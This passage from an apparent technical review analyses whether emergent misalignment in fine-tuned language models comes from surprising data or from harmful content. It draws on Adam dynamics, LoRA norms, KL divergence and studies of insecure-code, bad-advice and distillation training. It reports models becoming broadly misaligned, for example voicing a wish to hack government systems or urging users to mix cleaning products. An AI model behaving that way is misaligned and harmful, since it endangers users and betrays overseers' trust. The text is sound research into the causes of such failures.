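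If η = 0.00001 and a weight's gradient is always 0.1, then m̂ and √v̂ both equal 0.1, each step has length 0.00001, and the weight moves by 0.001 over 100 steps. It moves just as far if its gradient is always 10. If the gradient alternates between +10 and −10, √v̂ stays at 10, but the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in m̂. The weight then ends up only about 0.00002 from its starting value, and most of that comes from the first few steps, when m̂ averages only a few gradients.

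| Gradient at each step | Net change, gradient descent | Path length, Adam | Net change, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 every time | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| +10 and −10 in turn | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 |

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) rewrites the ratio in a way that makes the role of consistency plain:

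m/√v = sign(m) / √(1 + (v − m²)/m²).

Here v − m² is roughly the variance of the gradient. If the gradient hardly varies, the denominator is close to 1 and the weight moves by the full η. If the gradient's standard deviation is ten times its mean, the step shrinks to about a tenth of η. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) derives the same behaviour from a statistical interpretation of Adam, in which the step shrinks as noise grows relative to the signal.

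Adam can reverse the order that surprise would suggest. In the two-token model of the previous section, where token A starts with a probability of 0.7, data that is all A is less surprising than data that is 30% A. Consider a weight that adds directly to A's logit. Its average gradient has size 0.3 on the all-A data and 0.4 on the 30% data, so gradient descent initially moves it faster on the more surprising data. With Adam and one token per step, the all-A data gives the same gradient every time, and the weight moves by the full η. On the 30% data the gradient is sometimes −0.3 and sometimes 0.7, and the average step is only about 0.66η. Larger batches make the gradient more consistent and nearly remove the difference (the average step is 0.96η with 16 tokens per step), but the more surprising data still doesn't move the weight faster.

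Under Adam, well-predicted data can move a model as far as surprising data if its gradients consistently align. Harmful data might still cause the larger parameter change, because thousands of answers that all give bad advice may push many weights in the same direction. The larger change would then come from what the answers have in common, which is closer to the content explanation than to the high-loss explanation.

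Adam moves the weights even when the data is on-policy and the expected gradient is zero at the start. It divides the sampling noise by the noise's own size, so each weight takes a random walk whose scale hardly depends on the noise's strength. The weight's typical distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps it is about √100 · η = 0.0001, a tenth of the distance that steady gradients would give. After 10,000 steps it is a hundredth of the distance that steady gradients would give in the same number of steps.

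### Learning rate, number of steps and clipping

Kingma and Ba show that an Adam step usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate, η. The learning rate times the number of steps is therefore a rough limit on how far each weight can move. This limit is the same for good and bad data if the runs use the same settings.

How close a run comes to that limit also depends on when the large gradients occur. Suppose a weight's gradient on a surprising dataset is 10 for 50 steps, until the model has learned most of the data, and 1 for the next 50. The squares of the early gradients remain in v̂ and shorten the later steps, so at η = 0.00001 the weight moves by about 0.00065. A constant gradient of 0.1 would move it by 0.001 over the same 100 steps.

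Many training runs also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold, often 1. Under plain gradient descent with that threshold, gradients with norms of 5 and 50 produce equally long steps after clipping. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training, points out that rescaling the gradient has no effect under Adam if the factor is constant over all steps. The clipping factor changes from step to step, so clipping can still affect Adam's updates. Without clipping, a single spike in the gradient raises v̂ and, at β₂ = 0.999, shortens hundreds of later steps. Clipping the spike prevents this, so the parameters can move farther in total than they would without clipping.

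Rounding can erase small weight updates entirely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) investigated an earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights. In its experiments, the cause was bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Models trained in 32-bit precision performed identically, but their updates were not sparse. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.00001 rounds back to the original value. A hundred such steps leave the weight unchanged unless the software keeps a more precise copy.

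### Parameter change on surprising and familiar answers

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's parameters changed when it was fine-tuned on data of different perplexity. This is close to a direct test of premise 3, though with harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on short Python problems, using reference solutions, the model's rephrasings of them, or the model's own solutions. For the last kind, they sampled 32 attempts per problem and kept the one with the lowest perplexity among those that passed the problem's tests.

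The reference solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83, the rephrasings 1.69 and the model's own solutions 1.16. The norms of the resulting weight changes followed the same order, at 17.75, 7.31 and 6.53. The pattern was less clear in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where the norms were 5.69 for the reference solutions, 5.78 for the rephrasings and 4.03 for the model's own solutions.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama on the reference solutions but excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). These made up a little over a fifth of the tokens. The norm fell from 17.75 to 0.55, which looks like strong support for premise 3.

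However, it probably overstates the effect of the data. The masked run moved the weights one-twelfth as much as the run on the model's own solutions, which already contain few surprising tokens. In a separate comparison, training on the full reference solutions with no weight decay and 5% dropout (randomly switching off 5% of units) gave a norm of only 0.75. Such light dropout can hardly explain a fall from 17.75, so the runs presumably differed in something else, such as the learning rate or the stopping point. If so, the effect of masking might be closer to the difference between 0.75 and 0.55. Wu and colleagues do not name the optimizer, and they report equal step counts only for an analysis of the updates' rank.

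That rank analysis is better evidence. After 164 steps with identical settings, the reference solutions had produced more and larger singular values than the less surprising data in the attention layers that Wu and colleagues inspected. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the norms in those layers must have been larger too. If the optimizer was Adam, as is likely, a natural reason would be that the reference solutions gave more consistent gradients. Human solutions differ from the model's own style in much the same ways every time, while the gradients on the model's own solutions are mostly noise.

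The learning rate can matter as much as the data. With the reference solutions, Llama's scores on other tasks fell by an average of 34.7% at a learning rate of 0.00002, but by only 1.6% at 0.0000001.

### The norm of a LoRA update

For a LoRA adapter, the parameter change is the norm of the product ΔW = (α/r)BA, combined over all the adapted layers:

‖Δθ‖ = √(Σ_l ‖ΔW_l‖²),

where ‖ΔW_l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in layer l's update. The full product can be a very large matrix, but there is no need to form it, because ‖BA‖² equals the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), and both of these factors are only r by r.

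The norms of A and B alone can be misleading about how far the model has moved. While B is still zero, the model has not changed, but A has a substantial norm. Doubling B and halving A changes both norms but not the product. If the rank is above one, parts of the product can also cancel each other.

The norms of an adapter's two matrices, A and B, set an upper limit on the size of its update, ‖BA‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), but two runs with the same limit can have very different updates. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses these norms, which tend to stay on a similar scale during training, to summarize how far an adapter has moved. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) uses a closely related inequality to explain why weight decay, which AdamW applies to A and B separately, also restrains their product.

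*DeLoRA* (2025) avoids the problem by merging the adapter into the model and measuring the distance between the merged and original matrices. In an image-generation model, this distance grew with the learning rate. *Memorization* (2025) multiplies the adapter's A and B matrices to reconstruct 560 update matrices in a Llama model. The significant updates were concentrated in the early layers, where the fraction of weights affected was about seven times larger for attention than for MLP blocks. A single norm for the whole model would not show these differences between layers and block types.

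Norms are also hard to compare across training methods. In a reinforcement-learning experiment reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed the parameters about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did, and it left the embedding and output layers untouched. Norms grow with the number of weights, so moving each of a billion weights by only 0.001 gives a norm of about 32. Comparing parameter change between good and bad data therefore requires the same model and the same kind of fine-tuning.

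### KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model

Parameter change counts every weight equally, whether or not the model's answers depend on it, while KL divergence compares the models' answers. Let π₀ be the original model and π the fine-tuned one. KL(π₀‖π) is the average of log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x) over a set of prompts x and over answers y that the original model writes. To estimate it, one samples answers from the original model, scores each with both models and averages the differences. Token contributions add up, so long answers tend to give a larger KL divergence unless one divides by their length.

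Excess loss is also a KL divergence, but it measures how much there is to learn from the data, while KL(π₀‖π) measures how much the model's answers have changed. With a low learning rate or few steps, the excess loss can be large even though the answers have changed little.

Swapping the two models can change the KL divergence a great deal. Suppose the original model π₀ gives a malicious answer to some prompt with probability 0.0001, and the fine-tuned model π does so with probability 0.2. If we only distinguish malicious answers from all others, KL(π₀‖π) is 0.22 nats and KL(π‖π₀) is 1.34 nats. KL(π₀‖π) is averaged over the original model's answers, which are almost never malicious, so it mainly reflects that the model's usual answers have become somewhat less likely. If the original probability were one in a million, KL(π₀‖π) would hardly change, but KL(π‖π₀) would rise to 2.26 nats.

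Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(π₀‖π) the forward direction and KL(π‖π₀) the reverse. Reverse KL uses samples from the model being trained (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). It is therefore more sensitive to misbehaviour that was rare before fine-tuning, while forward KL is more sensitive to the loss of answers that used to be common.

The choice of prompts for measuring KL divergence matters at least as much. A model that has learned to write insecure code but is otherwise unchanged has a high KL divergence on coding prompts and almost none on questions about history. KL on the training prompts mainly measures how thoroughly the model has learned the narrow task. KL on unrelated prompts includes the broad change that update size is supposed to explain, so a high value there doesn't identify the cause of that change.

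Shenfeld and colleagues compared these measures in a small network trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and to recognize pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone in various ways and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, reverse KL for 93%, and the three norms of weight change they tried for only 34% to 58%.

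The fit was looser in their language models, at 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which estimated forward KL from 100 evaluation examples, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit accounts for 27% of the variation. KL predicted forgetting much better than parameter change did in the small network, but its accuracy elsewhere seems to depend on the setting.

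### The Fisher approximation

For small changes, the Fisher information matrix F links parameter change to KL divergence. It is the average of

∇log π₀(y|x) ∇log π₀(y|x)ᵀ

over the chosen prompts and the original model's answers. Write Δ for the vector of weight changes. Then

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

The expansion has no term proportional to Δ because KL has its minimum, zero, at Δ = 0, so its slope there is zero. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the error as of order ‖Δ‖³, provided that the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights.

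In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 1), a change of 0.1 in the first weight gives a KL of ½ · 100 · 0.01 = 0.5 nats. The same change in the second weight gives ½ · 1 · 0.01 = 0.005 nats. Both changes have a norm of 0.1, but the first alters the model's answers a hundred times as much, as measured by KL. A change of only 0.01 in the first weight is enough to give 0.005 nats.

Equal parameter changes can therefore produce different changes in behaviour. In Wu and colleagues' results, the masked run, with a norm of 0.55, improved Llama's scores on other tasks by 1.9% on average. Training on all the tokens with strong weight decay and dropout gave almost the same norm, 0.54, but the scores fell by 11.2%.

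Where the approximation holds, doubling a change quadruples the KL, and both directions of KL give the same value. In the example with malicious answers, the two directions gave 0.22 and 1.34, so that example is well outside the approximation's range. A model with substantial emergent misalignment may well be outside it too. In the experiment with digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a norm of weight change weighted by the Fisher matrix for the clothing task. If the approximation had held well, this norm should have closely tracked the change in the network's answers about clothing, but it accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. The changes may have been too large, or the estimate of the Fisher matrix too crude.

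For a single next token, F is related to the sensitivity J from the previous section by F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The middle factor is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, so a small change in the logits then hardly affects the KL.

Springer and colleagues estimated F for Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 100 safe answers in a safety dataset. In both models, F had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Changing the weights in most directions therefore has little effect on such answers, while changing them in a few directions has a large effect. A random change of a given norm would lie mostly outside those few directions, but there is no reason to expect training to change the weights randomly.

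They then used a compressed form of ΔᵀFΔ as an "overlap score" for models fine-tuned on different datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. After full fine-tuning, both kinds of bad advice gave scores similar to those of openly harmful data and well above those of ordinary data. A judge also rated the harmfulness of Llama's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The ratings followed a similar pattern, at 1.4 to 1.8 after ordinary data, 3.7 to 3.8 after bad advice and 4.5 after openly harmful data.

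However, the score cannot separate size from direction, because it rises both with the square of the update's norm and when the update lies along more sensitive directions. Two of the three ordinary datasets contained only 100 examples, so those runs may have been shorter and their updates smaller. Dividing the score by ‖Δ‖² would show whether bad advice also moves the weights in a more sensitive direction.

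With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness, even though risky financial advice raised Llama's harmfulness to 4.7 and the ordinary datasets left it between 1.1 and 1.3. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less informative. For LoRA experiments, measuring KL directly on a stated set of prompts is therefore safer than inferring it from the weights.

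## Whether larger changes spread further

Premise 4 of the size explanation is that a larger change to the model spreads further beyond the training domain. The closest evidence comes from training models on harmless but odd facts. How improbable a single word in the fact was to the model predicted how much that word later turned up where it did not belong. Experiments on harmful data and on forgetting are also relevant, but they measure the size of a change in other ways.

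### Surprising words that turn up elsewhere

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught language models one new text at a time and looked for traces of it in unrelated answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of twelve keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. One text links joy with the colour vermilion.

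While a model was going through ordinary fine-tuning or further general training, Sun and colleagues replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the new text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. Then they gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured how much more probable the keyword had become. The priming score is the average of this ratio over all the openings:

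priming score = average of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening).

After learning about vermilion and joy, the model also used vermilion for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

Sun and colleagues tried eight measurements, all taken before training, as predictors of the priming score, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above that threshold caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

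A ratio can mislead here because a rare word has a small denominator, so its score rises easily. But the pattern also appears within single keywords, where the texts share the same openings and therefore the same denominators.

Surprise predicts spread in this setting, but the size of the first gradient can't be the reason. The summed residual is 1.8 at a keyword probability of 0.1 and 1.998 at 0.001, so the first gradient is almost equally large on either side of the threshold. However, training must raise the log-odds of a surprising keyword further. To reach a probability of 0.9, the log-odds must rise by 4.4 if the keyword starts at 0.1, by 9.1 if it starts at 0.001, and by 13.7 if it starts at 0.00001. A surprising keyword's residual therefore stays near the maximum for longer.

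Sun and colleagues considered a similar idea, that memorizing a surprising text requires a larger change in probability and that priming accompanies this change. In PaLM 2, memorization and priming rose together over the first five steps, but in Llama and Gemma they did not. Sun and colleagues concede that the mechanism is still unknown.

The make-up of the batches may also have made the updates from surprising texts larger. Training used Adam, which largely cancels out the size of the gradients, but seven of the eight examples in each batch were ordinary ones that changed from step to step, adding noise. A stronger gradient from the repeated text stands out more from this noise, so Adam takes longer steps in its direction. In an emergent-misalignment run, every example is of the same kind, so this effect should give a surprising dataset less of an advantage.

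The keyword's probability predicted priming better than the loss on the whole text did. This fits poorly with the usual form of the size explanation, which starts from the average loss. If harmful answers behave like these texts, the probability of the few tokens that make an answer harmful should be a better predictor of spread than the average loss.

Priming was also much weaker, though still present, outside the keyword's theme. Openings about countries or jobs brought out a colour word far less than openings about colours did. This spread is much narrower than the one from insecure code to advice about a husband, and it involves a single word rather than the model's attitude to people.

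### Two ways to reduce priming

Sun and colleagues reduced priming by roughly 50 to 95% with two remedies, one that changes the text and one that changes the update. For the first, they had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword, so that related words lead up to the keyword. For instance, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion was rewritten to describe them first as a bright red-orange and then as "more accurately described as vermilion". The rewriting made the keyword far more probable. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original claim. Simply rephrasing the text or adding the claim's logical consequences reduced priming less.

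This comes close to holding content fixed while lowering surprise, and it is good evidence that surprise at the keyword is a cause of priming. However, the priming score counts only the keyword itself, so it would show no spread even if the model had started to describe sand as red-orange. Sun and colleagues say future work could include synonyms and related terms.

The second remedy was to undo the largest 8% of the parameter updates at the end of training and keep the rest. Median priming in PaLM 2 fell by 96%, while memorization of the new text stayed about the same and prediction of Wikipedia text got no worse. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Undoing only 4% had a mild effect, and keeping only the largest 15% preserved both memorization and priming.

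Undoing the largest 8% of the updates need not make the whole parameter change much smaller, so this result does not directly prove that large changes spread further than small ones. If the updates followed a normal distribution, the largest 8% would account for about 38% of the squared norm, and removing them would lower the norm by about a fifth. With heavier tails, the reduction would be greater. A fifth is small compared with the 96% fall in priming, so which weights moved must have mattered much more than how far the model moved overall. Under Adam, the weights that move furthest are those whose gradients are consistent from step to step, and these may be the weights that favour the keyword in any context.

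### Misalignment in tasks the model had learned well

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studies how earlier learning affects the spread of misalignment. Part of the study uses an artificial language in which every task has two acceptable types of answer, such as the last item of a sequence or the first. The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 model on this language, trained it to give one type of answer everywhere as a stand-in for alignment, and then retrained it to give the other type for one task in one domain. Neither type is worse than the other, so harmful content can't explain how far the new type spreads.

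The change spread more to other domains in tasks that the aligned model had performed more accurately. The surprise account predicts this, because a model that reliably gives one answer must give the other a low probability. But there were only six tasks, and the relation weakened when Askin and colleagues divided the spread by the change in the retrained domain. They suggest the pattern could also arise because a model uses the same computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so that changing it in one domain changes it in the others.

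A further experiment varied the share of pretraining data that contained the second type of answer. As this share rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other domains roughly doubled for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, and hardly changed for the easiest. If unfamiliarity alone made answers spread, more exposure in pretraining should have reduced the spread. However, the alignment stage came between pretraining and fine-tuning, and may have made the second type improbable in all the models, regardless of how much of it was in their pretraining data.

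### Longer training on harmful data

Training longer or faster on the same data can also make the change larger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with a model's loss at the end of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on datasets such as insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and chemistry answers written by people. In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the final loss fell, roughly with the logarithm of the loss.

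They then tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could reach the same loss with less damage to alignment. They trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice using several schedules, in which the rate fell smoothly, restarted, or cycled up and down. Among pairs of runs where one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, they recorded the largest difference in alignment score.

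With the 24 questions from earlier work, the largest difference was 16 points out of 100, but noise inflates this figure because it comes from the most extreme pair. The largest difference was only 1.5 points with 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, and about 4 points with 200 general questions. On the 320 questions, final loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at equal or lower loss, though the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

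This finding is compatible with the size explanation because the two concern different losses. The size explanation links a high loss before the update to a large effect, and it compares good data with bad. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared final losses among runs on harmful data. Runs of one model on one dataset all start from the same pre-update loss, so a lower final loss just means that the model has learned more of the harmful answers. Training on correct advice can also reach a low final loss, and it doesn't make a model malicious.

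The result does fit premise 4 within harmful data. Runs with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves, so much of the variation in final loss may come from the two rates used. A higher rate usually moves the weights further, and more training on bad advice made the model worse.

Tracking a single run over time is more informative. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code for a little over 40 steps, saving checkpoints about every five steps. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the latest checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse aligned than the same model trained on secure code. By then, the model had acquired at least 90% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of its eventual skill by step 8 on one random seed and all of it on the other.

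Stopping early can therefore avoid most of the misalignment without losing much task performance. Gradients tend to shrink as training succeeds, so if their size drives the spread, misalignment should appear early. Here it appeared after the model had mostly mastered the task. Accumulated parameter change fits better, because the weights can keep moving after the skill has levelled off. However, "not significantly worse" is a weaker finding than "equally good", and 720 answers per model may have been too few to detect a small early effect.

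This late appearance is compatible with the steady relation between loss and misalignment. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 late in training is as large as an early fall from 2 to 1, even though the model may have already stopped getting better at writing insecure code.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and its alignment gap with the secure-code version fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. If the service uses Adam and the number of steps was the same, each weight could move only about 3% as far as the default settings allow. Evidently the model can learn most of the skill within that limit, but most of the misalignment appears only when the weights can move further.

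Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all twelve open models, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task. Early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that advice about patient safety is much closer to test prompts about harm than code is. How much training a model can take before it misbehaves elsewhere thus depends on the subject of the data, much as priming depended on the theme of the keyword.

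### KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues make a stronger claim about size in their work on forgetting. They propose that the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, determines how much of its old ability a model loses, whatever the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with little forgetting and a smaller KL divergence.

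The most convincing test by Shenfeld and colleagues uses the small network that distinguishes even digits from odd ones. If the picture shows a 4, any even digit counts as correct, so many different sets of labels are perfectly accurate. They calculated which accurate labels were closest, in KL divergence, to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Equally accurate labels that were further away caused more forgetting. The choice of labels also changed the direction of the update, but two arbitrary labellings produced the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence, which makes direction a less likely explanation.

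Tests on language models give the idea weaker support. In *Retaining by Doing*, which tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting, but KL divergence predicted forgetting only loosely. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most settings. Models trained for two epochs on their own correct answers, all written before training began, still forgot a great deal. Having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. A fixed set of answers is on-policy for the original model but becomes less so as training changes the model.

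*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares on-policy and off-policy data under the same KL objective and learning rate, and finds no consistent advantage for on-policy data in preventing forgetting. The learning rate mattered much more. In one setting, lowering it removed most of the forgetting while accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. Some papers already assume the KL relation, as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) does explicitly.

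*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) helps explain why the relation can fail. It proves that KL divergence limits how much performance can fall on an old task if the divergence is measured on that task's own data. Keeping the divergence small on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough.

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the share of answers with any given property to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence per answer on the prompts being considered. If the divergence is 0.02 nats on unrelated questions, the share of misaligned answers there can't rise by more than 10 percentage points. A rise from zero to 20% needs at least 0.08 nats. Broad misbehaviour therefore requires some broad change in the answers. But 0.08 nats is only a minimum, and a model could reach it by changing its punctuation. The limit also applies only to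 the prompts on which KL is measured, so the divergence on coding prompts doesn't limit how much a model's answers about marriage can change.

### Forgetting and broad misbehaviour

Forgetting means that a model gets worse at something it could do before, whereas in emergent misalignment it coherently does something new. A model can forget in many ways, but hardly any of them lead it to praise enslaving humanity. Most lead to mistakes or nonsense, which the coherence filter in misalignment tests partly removes.

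If a safety-trained model forgets to refuse harmful requests, it becomes more harmful without having learned anything new. But the insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues mostly still refused such requests, so this kind of forgetting can't explain their misbehaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues checked more directly whether emergent misalignment is just forgotten safety training. If it were, a misaligned model should answer much like its pretrained version, which had no safety training. They compared the two on 320 questions from the harmfulness benchmark. For all seven models they tested, the misaligned version's harmlessness scores differed significantly from the pretrained version's. The two sets of scores were correlated across questions in six of the seven, but only weakly. The average correlation over all seven was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation.

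Forgetting may explain little of even this weak correlation, because some questions leave more room for harmful answers than others. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate prompts by how much room they leave for a coherent but misaligned answer, and prompts with higher ratings produced more such answers. Pretrained models also follow instructions poorly, so their answers are an imperfect stand-in for those of an assistant without safety training. Forgetting could still contribute, but a measure that predicts forgetting well doesn't necessarily predict misaligned answers.

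### When familiar data has the larger effect

A second experiment in the student project that trained a small Llama on bioethics answers goes against the surprise account. The students took 6,000 prompts from Tülu 3, a large collection of ordinary chatbot requests, with answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on these answers (off-policy data) and another on Llama's own answers to the same prompts, sampled at temperature 1 (on-policy data). GPT-4o then judged both copies' answers to the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test for misalignment.

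| Model | Average alignment score | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| After off-policy training | 79.85 | 75.42 |
| After on-policy training | 87.85 | 92.33 |

On-policy answers have no excess loss at the start, so the surprise account predicts almost no effect from them, but they raised alignment by 11 points. The answers from the larger models must have been more surprising to Llama, yet they raised alignment by only about three points, and the 95% intervals before and after training overlap (74.0 to 79.2 and 77.7 to 82.0). They also lowered coherence considerably, and the model sometimes broke off halfway through an answer and started again. When the students mixed the two kinds of data, both scores rose roughly in line with the on-policy share, and coherence exceeded its original level only when that share was above half.

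A likely reason for the improvement is that repeated training on a model's own samples makes unlikely words even less likely. A fixed set of answers omits most of the unlikely words that the model might have chosen, so several passes through it lower their probability. These small changes add up over a long answer. If the original model has a 0.5% chance at each token of choosing a word that derails the answer, it completes a 200-token answer without derailing 37% of the time. If training lowers the chance to 0.1%, that rises to 82%. The forward KL divergence for this change is only about 0.004 nats per token.

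The off-policy run may have made a larger change in a less useful direction. The model had to learn the vocabulary and habits of much bigger models, which have little effect on the alignment score. In the formula for a small change in behaviour, ‖Δθ‖ may have been larger and cos φ much smaller.

The on-policy run may have moved the weights just as far, since Adam moves them even when the data has little systematic signal. The students did not measure the loss, the KL divergence or the parameter change. Their result therefore counts against the idea that surprising data must have the broader effect, but it does not show whether a larger change spreads further for a given kind of data.

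Results from a one-billion-parameter model also may not hold for larger ones. Its original alignment score was low largely because its answers were weak, and the students attribute most of the gain to following the prompt more closely, which a larger model has less room to improve. The smallest models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, showed almost no emergent misalignment from insecure code, so the gap between bad and good data may barely exist at this scale. The students think longer training might reverse the outcome, as the small model learns more from stronger models' answers and starts to degrade from training on its own. The Tülu answers are also ordinary in both versions, so the experiment varies their authorship but doesn't test harmful data.

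Askin and colleagues found that familiar text had a strong effect in larger models, this time a harmful one. They used a teacher they had made misaligned and a well-behaved student, both from the same original model. In one method, the student imitated harmless-looking answers that the teacher had written. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, the teacher only assigned a probability to each token, and the student adjusted its probabilities towards the teacher's. Both methods used the same prompts and number of steps, and each used its own best learning rate.

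With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6.7% of answers were misaligned before training. The average rose to 57.6% after the student imitated the teacher's text and to 67.2% after it trained on its own. In a separate test, filtering misaligned answers out of the student's text didn't change the final rate, so the method does more than reinforce the few misaligned answers the student already gave. The text was as familiar to the student as possible, but the teacher's scores still pushed the student steadily in one direction. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. It does show that a model can become broadly misaligned without training on answers to which it assigns low probability.

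## Whether surprise or harmful content drives the broad effect

In most emergent-misalignment datasets, the answers are both harmful and improbable, so we can't tell from the results which property causes the broad effect. Data with only one of these properties is more useful, either harmless answers that a model would rarely write or harmful answers that the prompt makes likely.

### Harmless answers with a high loss

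Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 questions with correct but scatological answers. For example, the answer to a question about what one might find on a pavement is "Dog poo". Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dataset, and a separate Claude instance found nothing harmful in it. Bostock then asked the model each of the eight questions from the insecure-code work 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but much more common than in the original model, and they weren't just scatological. In some, the model said it wanted to hack into government systems, and in others it encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

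Bostock later added a control model, trained with the same settings on Claude's normal answers to the same questions. It gave fewer harmful answers, but Bostock doubted that it was the right control because the scatological run had started at a loss of about 6 nats and the control at about 3, and both ended near 1. In experiments that steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activity, the usual control is a random vector of the same length, but Bostock had not matched the lengths of the two updates.

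The loss fell by about 5 nats in one run and 2 in the other, but that doesn't mean the weights moved two and a half times as far. Both runs took 600 steps (200 examples, three epochs, one example per step) at the same learning rate. If OpenAI's service uses Adam, the limit on how far each weight could move was the same in both. If the loss was spread fairly evenly over the tokens, the first residuals were also close, because the residual is already near its limit at 3 nats, although it would have stayed high for longer in the scatological run. The starting losses are also imprecise, because each comes from a single answer, sometimes only two words long.

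In a 2025 follow-up post, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a reader kept the scatological subject but rewrote the answers in the language of non-dual mysticism, which denies any separation between self and world. One answer reads "The farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth." The loss started even higher, at about 7 nats, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers than Bostock's. Its answers scored high on harm only for the questions about making a quick buck and about an unwanted husband.

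The size explanation predicts the opposite order. But a critic of the follow-up objected that the model had mainly learned to talk like a mystic, and that nothing showed it had learned the scatological theme. Asked about being ruler of the world, it replied that all power is illusion. A model that talks like this is unlikely to recommend a crime, whatever else training has done to it. Two further runs suggest that the mysticism suppressed harmful answers. Training on scatological answers in an improved style without mysticism still led to harmful outputs, while training on mystical answers without scatology produced a model whose worst answer scored only 15 out of 100 for harm.

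These runs are good evidence that a high starting loss isn't enough to predict how much a model will misbehave, but they can't establish how large the effect of scatology is. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself cause 1–2% misalignment on such questions. With 1,600 answers per model, the sampling error on a rate of 1% is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the main uncertainty is how much the rate varies between training runs, which can't be estimated from one run per dataset.

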